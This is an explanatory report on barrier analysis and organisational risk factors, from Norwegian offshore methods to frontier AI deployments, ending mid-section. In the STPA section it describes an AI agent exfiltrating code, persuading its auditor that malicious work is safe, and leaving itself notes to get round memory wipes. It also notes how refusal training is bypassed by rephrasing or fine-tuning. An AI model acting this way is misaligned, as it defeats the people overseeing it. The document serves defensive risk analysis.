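# Risk analysis of layered safeguards in frontier AI deployment, including organisational controls

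## What barrier analysis is and how organisational factors entered it

Barrier analysis estimates how often something goes wrong despite the safeguards against it. The analyst picks an error or failure that could start an accident, lists in order the steps that ought to stop it, and works out how often all of those steps fail on the same occasion. The method is based on defence in depth, the principle that the failure of a single barrier should not lead to a major accident (Johansen, *Risk Assessment*). According to Sklet's *Safety barriers* (2006), this principle came from the nuclear industry, and the process industries adopted it under the name "multiple protection layers".

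From the 1990s onward, analysts tried to include organisational factors in their risk calculations. A check by a rested, well-supervised technician probably fails less often than the same check at the end of a double shift, so giving both the same failure probability will mislead anyone who relies on the calculation. Norwegian offshore researchers developed a full method to account for such differences, and nearly everything an analyst could borrow for an AI deployment comes from their work.

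### The vocabulary, in a pharmacy

A hypothetical pharmacy fills 50,000 prescriptions a year (all the numbers here are invented). About once in 1,000 prescriptions, the technician picks the right drug in the wrong strength, which comes to about 50 times a year. This slip is the *initiating event*, which is the error, failure or hostile act that starts the sequence.

Two *barriers* stand between the slip and the patient. A barrier is a technical, human or organisational step that can stop an unwanted sequence of events or limit its harm. Here the first is a barcode scanner and the second is a pharmacist, who compares the box with the prescription before handing it over. A *barrier diagram* shows one initiating event, the barriers in order, and the outcome when each works or fails. In the diagrams of Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues (2007), in *Operational risk analysis*, the closing report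 of the Norwegian project BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis), an arrow straight on means that the barrier worked and an arrow downwards means that it failed. The pharmacy's diagram holds this much information:

| Barrier | If it works | If it fails | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | Technician swaps the box | Wrong box goes to the pharmacist | 0.02 |
| Pharmacist's check | Pharmacist sends the box back | Patient goes home with the wrong strength | 0.049 |

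The last figure comes from a *fault tree*, a logical breakdown of one barrier's failure into the events that can cause it. The pharmacist may skip the check (0.02) or do it and overlook the error (0.03). Each of these is a *basic event*, the smallest failure with its own probability. Either one defeats the barrier, so the chance of failure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.049. Multiplying down the diagram gives 50 × 0.02 × 0.049, roughly 0.05 wrong boxes a year, or one every twenty years.

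Now a colleague leaves, the queue grows, and the pharmacist starts to skip one check in ten. The barrier's chance of failure rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127, and the pharmacy should expect a wrong box about every eight years. Nobody has removed a barrier, and the diagram looks exactly as it did before. Only the time pressure has changed, and time pressure is an *influencing factor*: a condition that stops nothing itself but changes how likely a basic event is. (Haste would probably make the technician slip more often too. Haugen and colleagues let influencing factors act on initiating events as well as on the barriers.)

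The multiplication assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but a box that the manufacturer had mislabelled would get past both the scanner and the pharmacist. A *shared cause* like this can make the true risk many times larger than the calculated one.

### Telling a barrier from an influencing factor

In a pharmacy, the second check is a barrier and the checker's haste is an influencing factor. This distinction is harder to see in a large company, because managers tend to list training, procedures and culture alongside alarms and shutdown systems as "layers" of protection.

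Confusing barriers with factors makes the risk estimate wrong. A barrier multiplies the estimated risk by its chance of failure, whereas a factor only changes the probability of some other event. If an analyst enters "strong safety culture" as a third barrier in the pharmacy, with a one-in-ten chance of failure, the estimate falls tenfold even though culture cannot itself catch a wrong box. If the probability of skipped checks already reflects the culture, the analyst has also counted it twice.

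Sklet noted in 2006 that the Norwegian offshore regulator had set requirements for barriers without clearly defining the word, and that specialists disagreed about what qualified. His doctoral thesis (Sklet, 2006) defines a barrier as any means, physical or not, planned to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events. Because the means must be planned, the definition excludes luck and conditions that merely happen to help.

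Seven years later the regulator was still finding large differences between companies in how they understood the requirements, and breaches that mattered for safety as a result. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2013) therefore offers a test. A barrier must have a performance requirement, such as a response time or a number of people on duty, and somebody must be able to verify it. An enterprise can survey its culture, but it will struggle to write a verifiable requirement for it, so culture fails the test. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway applies the same reasoning to several cases that an analyst of any industry will meet:

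- A written procedure is not a barrier, though it can describe the people and actions that are. The quality of the procedure is an influencing factor.
- A work permit (formal permission to begin a hazardous job) is not a barrier either. It can specify which barriers must be in place before the job starts.
- Management in general is not a barrier. A manager whose role is to order a shutdown by hand in an emergency is part of one, and so is the order.
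- A specific course that an operator must take in order to perform a barrier task belongs to that barrier's requirements. A general rule that operators hold a trade certificate is an influencing factor.

Maintenance is hard to classify. The regulator treats it as an influencing factor because it keeps barriers working, but Haugen and colleagues drew a fault tree for preventive maintenance as a barrier. One of their initiating events is the gradual degradation of equipment such as a valve seal, and a maintenance round can interrupt that sequence before any gas escapes. The two positions are consistent if the analyst asks of each item whether it can interrupt the sequence that follows a given initiating event. The same activity may then be a barrier in one diagram and an influencing factor in another.

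BORA includes a real check similar to the pharmacist's. After maintenance work on a platform, a third party may have to check the job, a barrier that the BORA report lists as "3rd party control of work". One basic event in this barrier's fault tree is that the plan specified the check but nobody performed it. The BORA analysts tied four influencing factors to this event: time pressure, work practice (whether people on the platform habitually follow checklists or accept shortcuts), supervision and communication. The experts who judged the factors' importance ranked work practice first and time pressure, the most obvious one, last.

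The original documents use other names for the same thing. BORA uses "risk influencing factor" and the regulator uses "performance influencing factor". BORA also uses the term "barrier block diagram" for a form of event tree.

### Why offshore analysts looked beyond the equipment

According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale study to combine fault trees and event trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norwegian oil and gas companies followed the nuclear example with their first quantitative risk analyses around 1980. *Activity-based risk analysis for process plant operations* (Haugen, Edwin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the only purpose of those analyses was to help engineers choose a safer design. The designers knew the layout and equipment but did not yet know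 who would run the platform or how, so they assumed that operations would be about average for the industry.

That was reasonable when a platform was being designed, but much less so twenty years into its life, when the work varies from day to day and the equipment stays the same. The standard models still calculated the frequency of gas leaks from the amount of equipment, such as valves and flanges. But over half of the gas leaks on the Norwegian continental shelf were connected to work on the plant by operations or maintenance personnel. The models accounted for this work, the largest influence on leak frequency, only through historical averages, so managers could not see its effect or act on it.

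*Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Skogdalen, 2011) gives a matching figure for 2001 to 2005, when manual intervention caused half of the leaks from hydrocarbon systems. Crews had often partly deactivated the engineered defences during these operations to avoid disturbing stable production, which should worry anyone who relies on layered safeguards. Both figures come from the same continental shelf and probably overlap, so they count as one good piece of evidence. They show where leaks start, but the analysts needed influencing factors to explain why one crew causes more leaks than another.

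They built on earlier methods for including organisational factors in risk analysis. The work process analysis model (WPAM) dates from 1994, I-RISK from 1998, and the Organisational Risk Influence Model (ORIM), which was made for offshore use, from 2001. Skogdalen finds that all such methods have a list of organisational factors, a way to measure them, and a technique for linking the measurements to the technical risk model. The methods differ in which factors they choose and how much influence they give each one.

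BORA began in 2003. It used investigation reports of actual leaks to sort the causes into six groups of initiating events, and diagrammed the barriers against each. Its list of influencing factors drew partly on the schemes in I-RISK and WPAM. Each factor gets a *weight* for how strongly it affects a given basic event and a *score* from A (best in the industry) to F (worst) for its state on the platform in question. The weights and scores together determine a multiplier for the *average probability*, the figure that holds when every factor is at the industry average. Case studies with ConocoPhillips Norge and Statoil in 2004 and 2005 applied the method, and Haugen and colleagues concluded that it was feasible and well suited to comparing measures for reducing risk. Feasibility means only that analysts could carry out the method, and doesn't show that platforms with worse scores go on to leak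 more.

OTS, a method for assessing operational safety conditions, followed BORA in 2007, and Risk_OMT followed in 2012, according to *Quantitative risk modelling of maintenance work on major offshore process equipment* by Zhen, Vinnem and colleagues. Risk_OMT treats the scores as uncertain and links working conditions to the management decisions behind them. Zhen and colleagues describe BORA as recognised by the offshore industry, but note that data on the factors are scarce for all these methods, so they rely on expert judgement.

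Even after organisational factors were recognised as important, risk analyses did not routinely include them. Skogdalen and Jan Erik Vinnem graded 15 offshore risk analyses on four levels. At the first level, analysts counted valves, flanges and shipping arrivals but did not mention human or organisational factors. At the second, they discussed these factors, sometimes after interviewing the crew, but did not adjust the numbers to reflect them. The third required systematic data and an adjusted model, which BORA provides. None of the analyses reached the fourth level, where the analysis guides daily management. In a companion review of drilling risk, Skogdalen and Vinnem found that analysts based blowout frequencies largely on the number of drilling operations. Yet most of the findings about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout concerned work practice, competence, communication, procedures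 and management.

The effort required was part of the reason. The BORA report had promised a "relatively limited increase" in effort over existing methods. Nine years later Stein Haugen and Vinnem, who co-wrote it, were among those who wrote that complexity and the work of extending existing analyses had significantly limited BORA, OTS and Risk_OMT as aids to real-time decisions. An analyst who borrows the method also inherits an older and more fundamental problem. Skogdalen, drawing on a 2004 article by Mosleh and Chang, writes that many methods of this kind lack a sufficient theoretical or experimental basis, and that their numbers often come from experts using arbitrary scales.

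### Frontier AI deployments and how far they have adopted the method

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A deployment is such a system in use by paying customers or the developer's own staff. It includes the model, the tools the model can operate, the software that runs it, the interface, and the people who oversee all of these.

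Before release, developers usually filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and hire testers to attack it (red teaming). Once the system is running, they use smaller models called classifiers to screen requests and answers. They confine agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, to isolated computing environments, and they limit who can use the riskiest capabilities. Automated monitors raise alarms, staff review the alarms and approve or block certain actions, and someone has the authority to stop a release or shut a system down. Several of these safeguards are human checks, which can fail in the same two ways as the pharmacist's check, because the reviewer doesn't look or because the reviewer looks and misses the problem.

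AI developers have adopted the general idea of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites OpenAI's statement that defence in depth is a core principle, and defends the approach on the ground that no single technique guarantees sufficiently high safety. This argument supports having several barriers but includes no estimate of how often they all fail.

Barrier diagrams also appear in AI risk research. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contains a small worked bow tie, a diagram with causes and preventive barriers on the left of a critical event and consequences and mitigating barriers on the right. The critical event is that a human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent. The preventive barriers include red teaming and interpretability tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings), and the mitigating ones include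 human oversight and planned incident response. Red teaming raises the maintenance question again. A test before release can keep a dangerous model from being released, but it can't block a customer's later request for help with an attack, although it may have led to a better classifier.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) used the bow tie diagram as an interview aid. Developers of AI agents put a risk they had tried to mitigate at the centre, then named its causes, their controls, and the difficulties and trade-offs they had met in applying those controls. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) instead applies a technique from a different tradition, which models a system as nested control loops.

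Probabilities are harder to obtain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes event trees and fault trees as ways to build scenarios, to which analysts then attach probabilities. But Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance. That assumption works for a pump, but a language model in open-ended use can fail in ways that hide the error, for reasons nobody can determine by inspecting its workings. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues that replaces point probabilities from failure records with broad bands and a written account of the assumptions. The European Union's Code of Practice asks providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what that is. Ziosi and colleagues judge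 the use of established safety engineering and hazard analysis on frontier AI to be "comparatively limited".

Some safety researchers object to the layered model itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists the "Swiss cheese" model, where an accident happens when the holes in successive slices line up, among the ideas that safety science has outgrown, because it assumes that failures are random when risk depends on how a system is built. Accounting for influencing factors and shared causes partly answers this objection, since both make failures depend on conditions, but it does not address the further point that designing out a hazard is better than adding any number of barriers against it. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a later memorandum under the old title, likewise puts safe and robust solutions first and presents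 barriers as additional protection for when those fail.

The organisational side is the least developed. *Unsafe at any AUC* offers a high-level taxonomy of organisational failings from past disasters, which could help an analyst choose factors but does not measure them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that audits of system and organisational safety are not common in the AI ecosystem, which means that much of the evidence needed for scoring does not yet exist. No published study appears to have scored organisational factors for a frontier AI deployment as BORA does. The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from searches of research preprints posted since June 2025, judged by title and excerpt, which would have missed a developer's internal analysis.

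## Drawing the events and barriers for an AI deployment

An analyst should draw the whole sequence before estimating any probability, because a missing event or misplaced barrier will distort every later estimate. The drawing has four steps: specify the unwanted outcome, list the initiating events that could lead to it, put the barriers in order, and break each barrier's failure into basic events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* requires much the same of a well-formed scenario, plus a statement of the preconditions, such as the customer already having access to a version of the model with looser safeguards.

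### Fixing the outcome and listing what could start it

The outcome has to be something people can count. BORA's diagrams for technical degradation separate leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second from smaller ones, because Haugen and colleagues could assume that companies reported every leak above that size to the regulator. An outcome defined as "harmful use of the model" has no such threshold.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard, the event and the consequence. For biological weapons, these are a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of a pathogen, and mass injury. Chin treats the capability as a hazard because the same knowledge also serves medical research, so a sequence starts only when someone uses the model.

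The developer cannot see what happens in someone else's laboratory, and nearly all of its barriers act long before any pathogen is released. It therefore makes sense to end the diagram at the last point the developer can observe, when the customer receives an answer that materially helps with a weapon. BORA's diagrams likewise end at the leak, before any explosion.

Haugen and colleagues identified initiating events by classifying 94 leaks from investigation reports. Two people classified some of the reports independently and compared their results. The team first grouped the scenarios by cause, but during the case studies they regrouped them by the barriers that apply, so that one diagram could cover a whole group. The AI examples below are suggestions and do not come from BORA.

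| BORA group | Offshore example | Possible AI counterpart | Did BORA draw a diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical degradation | Corrosion | A classifier misses more as attackers change their wording | Yes |
| Human error that lies dormant | Valve in the wrong position after maintenance | Test environment still connected to the internet after set-up | Yes |
| Human error with immediate effect | Operator opens the wrong valve | Engineer publishes confidential model files by mistake | No, since nothing stands between the error and the leak |
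| Process disturbance | Overpressure | A surge of traffic overloads the screening service | Yes |
| Inherent design error | Unknown weakness in the design | Training has left a harmful tendency that nobody knows about | No, since nobody can plan a specific barrier against an unknown error |
| External event | Falling object | Outage at a cloud provider | No, since the cause lies outside the process |

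The groups without a diagram still belong on the list, because an estimate that omits them covers only the failures that are easy to draw. Haugen and colleagues recommend a robust design with ample safety margins to guard against design errors. These errors probably matter more for a language model than for a platform, because so little of a model's behaviour follows from a written design.

None of the six groups covers deliberate attacks, so the analyst of an AI deployment has to add a seventh. Unlike corrosion, a hostile customer can search for weak points by trying one wording after another until something gets through. The chance that a barrier fails therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker makes and how much they learn from each.

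The list can grow very long. BORA kept it manageable by concentrating on three of its seven types of operation, which accounted for more than 95% of the leaks. AI developers have no published breakdown of this kind, so an analyst will have to start from the company's own incident and near-miss records.

### Misuse of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so every request passes through equipment the developer controls. Suppose the initiating event is that someone who wants help with a biological weapon applies for an account.

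The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, sorts the available safeguards into five types: access control, detection and intervention, behavioural alignment, capability limitation, and support for the wider ecosystem. A barrier diagram needs them in the order in which the sequence meets them:

1. The developer verifies the applicant's identity and decides which capabilities the account may use (access control).
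2. A classifier screens the request (detection and intervention).
3. The model refuses, because its developer trained it to (behavioural alignment).
4. The model tries to answer but lacks the knowledge, because the developer filtered it out of the training data (capability limitation).
5. A second classifier screens the answer before the customer sees it (detection and intervention).

If all five barriers fail, the customer has the answer. Staff may later notice the account and suspend it, which limits how much more help the customer gets. Support for the wider ecosystem, such as sharing warnings with governments, mostly takes effect after this point, so it belongs in a diagram that continues to the attack itself.

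Data filtering belongs in the list as a passive barrier, even though the developer did it months before the customer applied. BORA's diagram for overpressure also includes a passive barrier. After two protection systems, the last barrier is the design margin, the residual strength of the steel. Knowledge missing from the model can likewise stop the sequence without anyone having to act.

The Frontier Model Forum also describes how some of these layers fail. A customer can supply knowledge the model lacks during the conversation. Attackers can get past refusal training by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it completely. A developer that lets customers train the model further therefore needs a separate diagram for those customers, in which refusal training gets little or no credit.

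The catalogue explicitly excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. It is a good source of technical barriers but contains few influencing factors.

A common mistake is to draw two barriers where there is only one. BORA distinguishes the *barrier function* (what has to happen, such as "detect the error") from the *barrier system* that carries it out and the *elements* that make up the system. Suppose the output classifier flags suspicious answers and holds them for a human reviewer, who sees only those answers. The classifier and the reviewer are elements of one barrier, because both have to work for a dangerous answer to be blocked. If the classifier misses 10% of dangerous answers and the reviewer wrongly clears 20% of those it flags, the barrier's failure rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. Treating them as two barriers and multiplying their failure rates would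 give 2%, which is fourteen times too low.

### Breaking a barrier into basic events

BORA's fault trees divide the causes of a barrier's failure into three branches. *Inadequate functionality* means that the barrier does not cover the case, or that nobody put it into operation. *Technical failure* means that equipment breaks down. *Human error* covers mistakes in preparing the work and in doing it. Applied to the two elements of the screening barrier, they give basic events such as these:

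| Branch | Output classifier | Human review of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate functionality | The developer never switched it on for this product; it cannot recognise this type of disguised answer | Staff review only a sample of the flags; the plan requires a review but nobody does it |
| Technical failure | The classifier times out and the software delivers the answer unscreened | A software fault keeps the conversation out of the review queue |
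| Human error | An engineer enters the wrong threshold, or forgets to restore it after a trial | The guidance is wrong; the reviewer ignores it; the reviewer applies it incorrectly |

When a classifier runs without fault but still passes a dangerous answer, it makes sense to treat the miss as inadequate functionality rather than a breakdown, although the choice is not obvious. Haugen and colleagues do the same for an inspection method that cannot detect every critical crack. Separating the two matters because they need different data. Service records show how often a classifier was unavailable, but only testing with realistic attacks can estimate how often it is fooled.

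BORA also places "specified but not performed" under functionality rather than human error. An unperformed check often results from a decision about staffing or priorities, whereas a reviewer who misreads a conversation has made a slip. BORA has no technical branch for human checks, but reviewers of AI conversations work entirely through software, so their tree needs one.

The analyst can stop dividing an event into smaller ones when each has a probability that someone could estimate and a single set of influencing factors. For example, "the reviewer makes a mistake" is too broad. Time pressure may lead a reviewer to ignore the guidance, while poor training may lead them to misapply it, and the analyst will want to score those conditions separately.

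### A test environment left connected to the internet

The second sequence involves no attacker, and its barriers are mostly human checks, so it suits BORA's methods better. It is the running example from here on.

A developer wants to evaluate how well an AI agent can attack computer systems. An engineer builds an isolated environment for the evaluation and connects it to the internet to download software. The engineer should close the connection after an hour but forgets. This error is dormant because it has no immediate effect. The unwanted outcome is that the evaluation starts while the environment can still reach the internet. A further diagram would cover whether the agent then uses the connection, just as one would cover whether gas ignites after a leak.

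BORA's diagram for dormant errors has three barriers, which carry over almost unchanged. Offshore, the technician checks the work, another person checks it independently, and the crew then verifies the state of the system, for instance with a leak test. In the AI version:

- The engineer goes through a checklist. If this reveals the open connection, the engineer closes it and the sequence ends.
- If not, a second engineer checks the environment and has the same chance to end it.
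- If the second engineer also misses the connection, an automated network test tries to contact an outside address from inside the environment. If it succeeds, the software refuses to start the evaluation.
- If the network test fails too, the evaluation starts with the connection open.

The basic events follow BORA's fault trees, with small changes to the network test:

| Branch | Engineer's self-check | Second engineer's check | Automated network test |
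|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate functionality | The required check does not cover the connection; the engineer skips the check | The required check does not cover the connection; the second engineer skips the check | The test does not try every route out; nobody runs the test |
| Technical failure | None | None | The tool breaks down and reports the connection as closed |
| Human error | The checklist contains an error; the engineer works from memory; the engineer uses the checklist but overlooks the connection | The same three errors, by the second engineer | The test script contains an error; an engineer overrides a warning; an engineer tests the wrong environment |

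For the outcome to occur, at least one event in each column must happen. A *minimal cut set* is the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause an outcome, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests using such sets to decide what to quantify first. The columns contain five, five and six basic events, so there are 150 combinations of one event from each column.

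Some combinations contain fewer events. If both engineers work from the same checklist and it omits the connection, that one omission defeats two barriers and leaves only the network test. The analyst should give such an event the same name in both trees, so that whoever does the arithmetic later can see that it is a single event.

BORA's forms also record when the error enters the system, when the outcome would occur, and what the analysts assumed. These entries are easy to skip, but here they would show that the error arises during set-up and takes effect when the evaluation starts, so every barrier has to act in that interval.

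### Sorting controls into barriers and influencing factors

A real developer has many controls that do not fit neatly into the diagram. BORA's definitions and the Norwegian regulator's demand for a verifiable performance requirement suggest a rule for sorting them, though nobody appears to have tested it on AI deployments.

The analyst chooses one initiating event, assumes that it has just happened, and asks whether each control can stop the sequence or limit the harm. A control that can is a barrier, provided somebody can write a performance requirement for it and check that the requirement is met. A control that cannot is an influencing factor if it changes the probability of the initiating event or of a particular basic event, and the analyst should write down which event it affects. A control that does none of this stays out of the diagram, even if it is valuable elsewhere.

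In the running example, a safety committee that meets monthly is not a barrier, because it cannot close a connection that somebody left open this morning. It may still influence the result, for example by insisting on second checks. If the initiating event is instead that a team proposes to release a model whose safeguards have failed a test, a committee can stop the sequence, and so act as a barrier, if it must see the test results and the release requires its approval. The requirement for this barrier might specify the evidence the committee must receive and the number of members who must attend. A committee that only gives advice is an influencing factor in both diagrams.

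**A release deadline** is an influencing factor because it never stops anything. It acts through time pressure, and the analyst should attach it to specific events such as "the second engineer skips the check" or "an engineer overrides a warning". Entering it once as a general penalty on the whole deployment would hide which events it affects.

**A whistleblowing channel.** An employee's report takes days or weeks to have an effect, which is far too slow for the running example. But a report could end a sequence that can run for months, such as one where a manager has quietly told staff to stop reviewing flagged conversations. The company can set and verify a deadline for handling reports, but it cannot require that someone notices the problem and is willing to report it. An analyst who draws the channel as a barrier should therefore include "nobody who knows reports it" as a basic event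 and expect a high probability of failure. In most other diagrams the channel is an influencing factor, because people who can safely report shortcuts may take fewer of them.

**An on-call rota** has to be split into separate elements of the diagram. The engineer who answers an alarm and shuts the system down is part of a barrier, and the number of people on duty is one of the barrier's performance requirements. A gap in the rota is a basic event, "nobody is on duty", in the functionality branch. If several nights on call leave engineers tired, their fatigue is an influencing factor on how well they respond.

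### Published bow ties for AI

The few published bow ties for AI cover much broader events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* uses a loss-of-control bow tie as an illustration in a comparison of techniques. The diagram lists causes such as deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims), but does not show which barrier stops which cause or in what order, and it has no basic events, influencing factors or probabilities. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) mention a 2022 bow tie that maps the controls around deploying a harmful AI system. They recommend the technique to developers because it is simple and focuses on controls.

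A diagram at this level can show a board that nobody has planned for one side of the problem, but it cannot be used for calculation, because there is no agreed point at which "loss of control" occurs and it could arise through hundreds of different sequences of events.

Anyone who puts numbers on these diagrams has little to use except expert guesses, and simulation can make the guesses look like measurements. Suppose experts guess that each of six causes adds between 1 and 3 percentage points to the probability of losing control. If a simulation draws the six values independently thousands of times, about 90% of the totals will fall between about 10% and 14%. The range is this narrow only because high and low draws cancel out. If the experts share a bias, the total could be as low as 6% or as high as 18% with every value still inside its stated range, and the true values may lie outside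 those ranges. The diagrams also often place one barrier, such as interpretability tools, on several branches, and a simulation that lets it fail independently on each branch will understate the risk further.

### STPA, the main alternative

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) models a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller may be a person, a team or a program. Harm occurs when this control is inadequate, which can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

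The analysis has four stages. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, and then draws the control structure. Third, the analyst checks whether each command in that structure could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur.

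*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied this to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to send out confidential code. A weaker but trusted model rates the agent's work for signs of danger, a human auditor inspects suspicious cases, and a safety team can shut the deployment down. Among the scenarios it found were these:

- The team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown, because research managers want the work finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
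- The agent persuades the auditor that a malicious piece of work is safe. Nobody checks the auditor's decisions, and the auditor may have dealt with the same agent for a long time.
- The software orders the agent's memory to be wiped, but a bug prevents it and nothing confirms that the wipe succeeded.
- The agent leaves notes to itself in ordinary files, which gets round the memory wipes without any component breaking down.

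The last scenario would be hard to find with a fault tree, where the analyst starts from barriers and asks how they fail. The shutdown scenario is just as useful, because it connects a commercial pressure to a particular safety decision.

The study is modest evidence for the method. It analysed a published sketch of a safety argument, not a real deployment, and the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so gaps were to be expected. The study did not compare the method with another on the same system, and the paper accepts that other systematic approaches might have found the same causes. It also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's systems. By Google's own assessment, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services.

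STPA is the better choice when the parts of a system act on one another in loops, particularly when the AI can influence the people meant to check it. It also suits new deployments with no failure data. Chin similarly recommends traditional techniques for linear risks, such as the misuse of a model for biological weapons, and methods like STPA for non-linear ones. Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political interactions as well as failing components.

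That objection is persuasive for loss of control in general, but much less so for a connection that an engineer forgot to close. Koessler and Schuett set aside techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, though they note that these might become more relevant. The running example consists almost entirely of such tasks. STPA is also qualitative, so a manager cannot use it to determine whether a second engineer or a better network test would prevent more failures per year.

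The 2025 paper proposes STPA as a check on the coverage of other methods but does not combine it with barrier diagrams, although this is fairly easy to do. An unsafe command usually becomes an initiating event or a basic event, and many of its causes become influencing factors. For example, "the agent persuades the auditor" is a basic event in the human-error branch of the review barrier, influenced by the auditor's long contact with one agent. "The team delays the shutdown" is another basic event, influenced by commercial pressure and by how much authority the security staff have. Scenarios that fit no chain should be listed beside the diagram, so that readers of the final number know what it excludes.

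Applying the four questions to the running example, where the command is "close the connection", reveals a gap in the diagram. The question about order raises the case where the engineer closes the connection, both checks and the network test confirm it, and someone then reopens it to download a missing package just before the evaluation starts. The outcome occurs even though every barrier has worked. The analyst should add "someone reopens the connection after the checks" as a separate initiating event, which currently has no barriers behind it. Repeating the network test at launch and at intervals during the evaluation would add a barrier.

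## Setting average failure probabilities for technical and human barriers

Once the barrier diagram and its fault trees are drawn, the analyst needs a frequency for the initiating event and an average probability for every basic event before adjusting for supervision or time pressure. Haugen and colleagues took these values from leak reports, reliability studies and handbooks of human error. An analyst of an AI deployment will find test results for some technical barriers and old handbook values for human ones, and will have to use judgement for much of the rest.

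### How often the sequence starts

For initiating events that arise from people's work, Haugen and colleagues use a simple formula:

frequency of the initiating event = operations per year × probability of the event per operation

On Statfjord B, a large Norwegian production platform, one year's work orders included 448 jobs on depressurised equipment. BORA's average probability of leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance is 0.05. If each job involved setting valves, the crew would make this error about 22 times a year, counting errors that a later check might catch. BORA's range for the probability is 0.01 to 0.1, so the number could be anywhere from 4 to 45.

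Haugen and colleagues found such counts of operations hard to obtain, so they suggested splitting the platform's total leak frequency by cause. The shares come from the investigation reports (dormant human errors caused 44% of the leaks and technical failures 31%). Because leaks are outcomes, this method counts only the errors that got past every barrier. A developer that keeps an incident register but doesn't count operations will be tempted to use it, but multiplying the result by the barriers' failure probabilities would count the barriers' effect twice.

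BORA groups jobs into one type of operation when the same influencing factors apply to all of them. On that principle, different AI sequences need different units:

| Initiating event | Operation to count | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer leaves a test environment connected | Environment set-up | Infrastructure logs |
| An agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete | Agent run, or step within a run | Agent logs |
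| Someone seeks help with a biological weapon | Hostile customer | Suspended accounts, expert estimates |
| A team proposes to release a model whose safeguards failed a test | Release | Release records |

Setting an average failure probability for agent runs is difficult because they vary so much in length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the hazard per opportunity, which here means per step. If an agent has a 0.001 chance of a destructive error at each step, a run of 10 steps has a 1% chance of at least one such error, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Counting runs is therefore useful only if they are similar in length. Even a per-step measure is approximate, since one early error can cause several later ones.

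For misuse, it is easier to estimate how many hostile customers there are and how hard each will try than to use the request as the unit, because a hosted model may receive millions of harmless requests for every hostile one, and a determined attacker sends many. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to ask domain experts for such estimates, including the attackers' resources and their willingness to spend time getting round the safeguards.

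In the running example, suppose the developer sets up 200 test environments a year (an invented figure). Closing the connection resembles resetting a valve, because in both cases someone has to undo a temporary change. With BORA's failure probability of 0.05, engineers would leave the connection open 10 times a year on average.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the developer deliberately leaves the connection open in 1,000 trial environments, and the automated network test detects it every time. If the test misses an open connection with probability *p*, the chance of 1,000 detections is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance is about 5% at *p* = 0.003 and smaller at any higher value, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.3%.

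The same reasoning works for any number of trials. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred trials without a miss support a bound of 3%, and a developer who wants to claim a failure probability below 0.01% needs 30,000. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

This bound is the highest plausible value, not the average probability. Using it as the average overstates the risk, but using zero is much worse because it makes the risk of the whole sequence zero. A reasonable middle value is 0.7/*n*, the miss rate at which there would have been a 50% chance of seeing no misses. For the network test, this gives an average of 0.07%, with 0.3% as the upper end of the range.

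The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and representative and that nothing has changed since. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 network configurations with 50 repeats each, and the test always gives the same result on the same configuration, the developer has in effect run 20 trials, and the bound is about 14%. If every trial leaves the same route open, the results provide no evidence about other routes. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each safety layer around an AI agent should carry its own certified probability. They list dependent trials and conditions that drift after deployment among the remaining obstacles.

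### Why the bound fails against attackers, and what to measure instead

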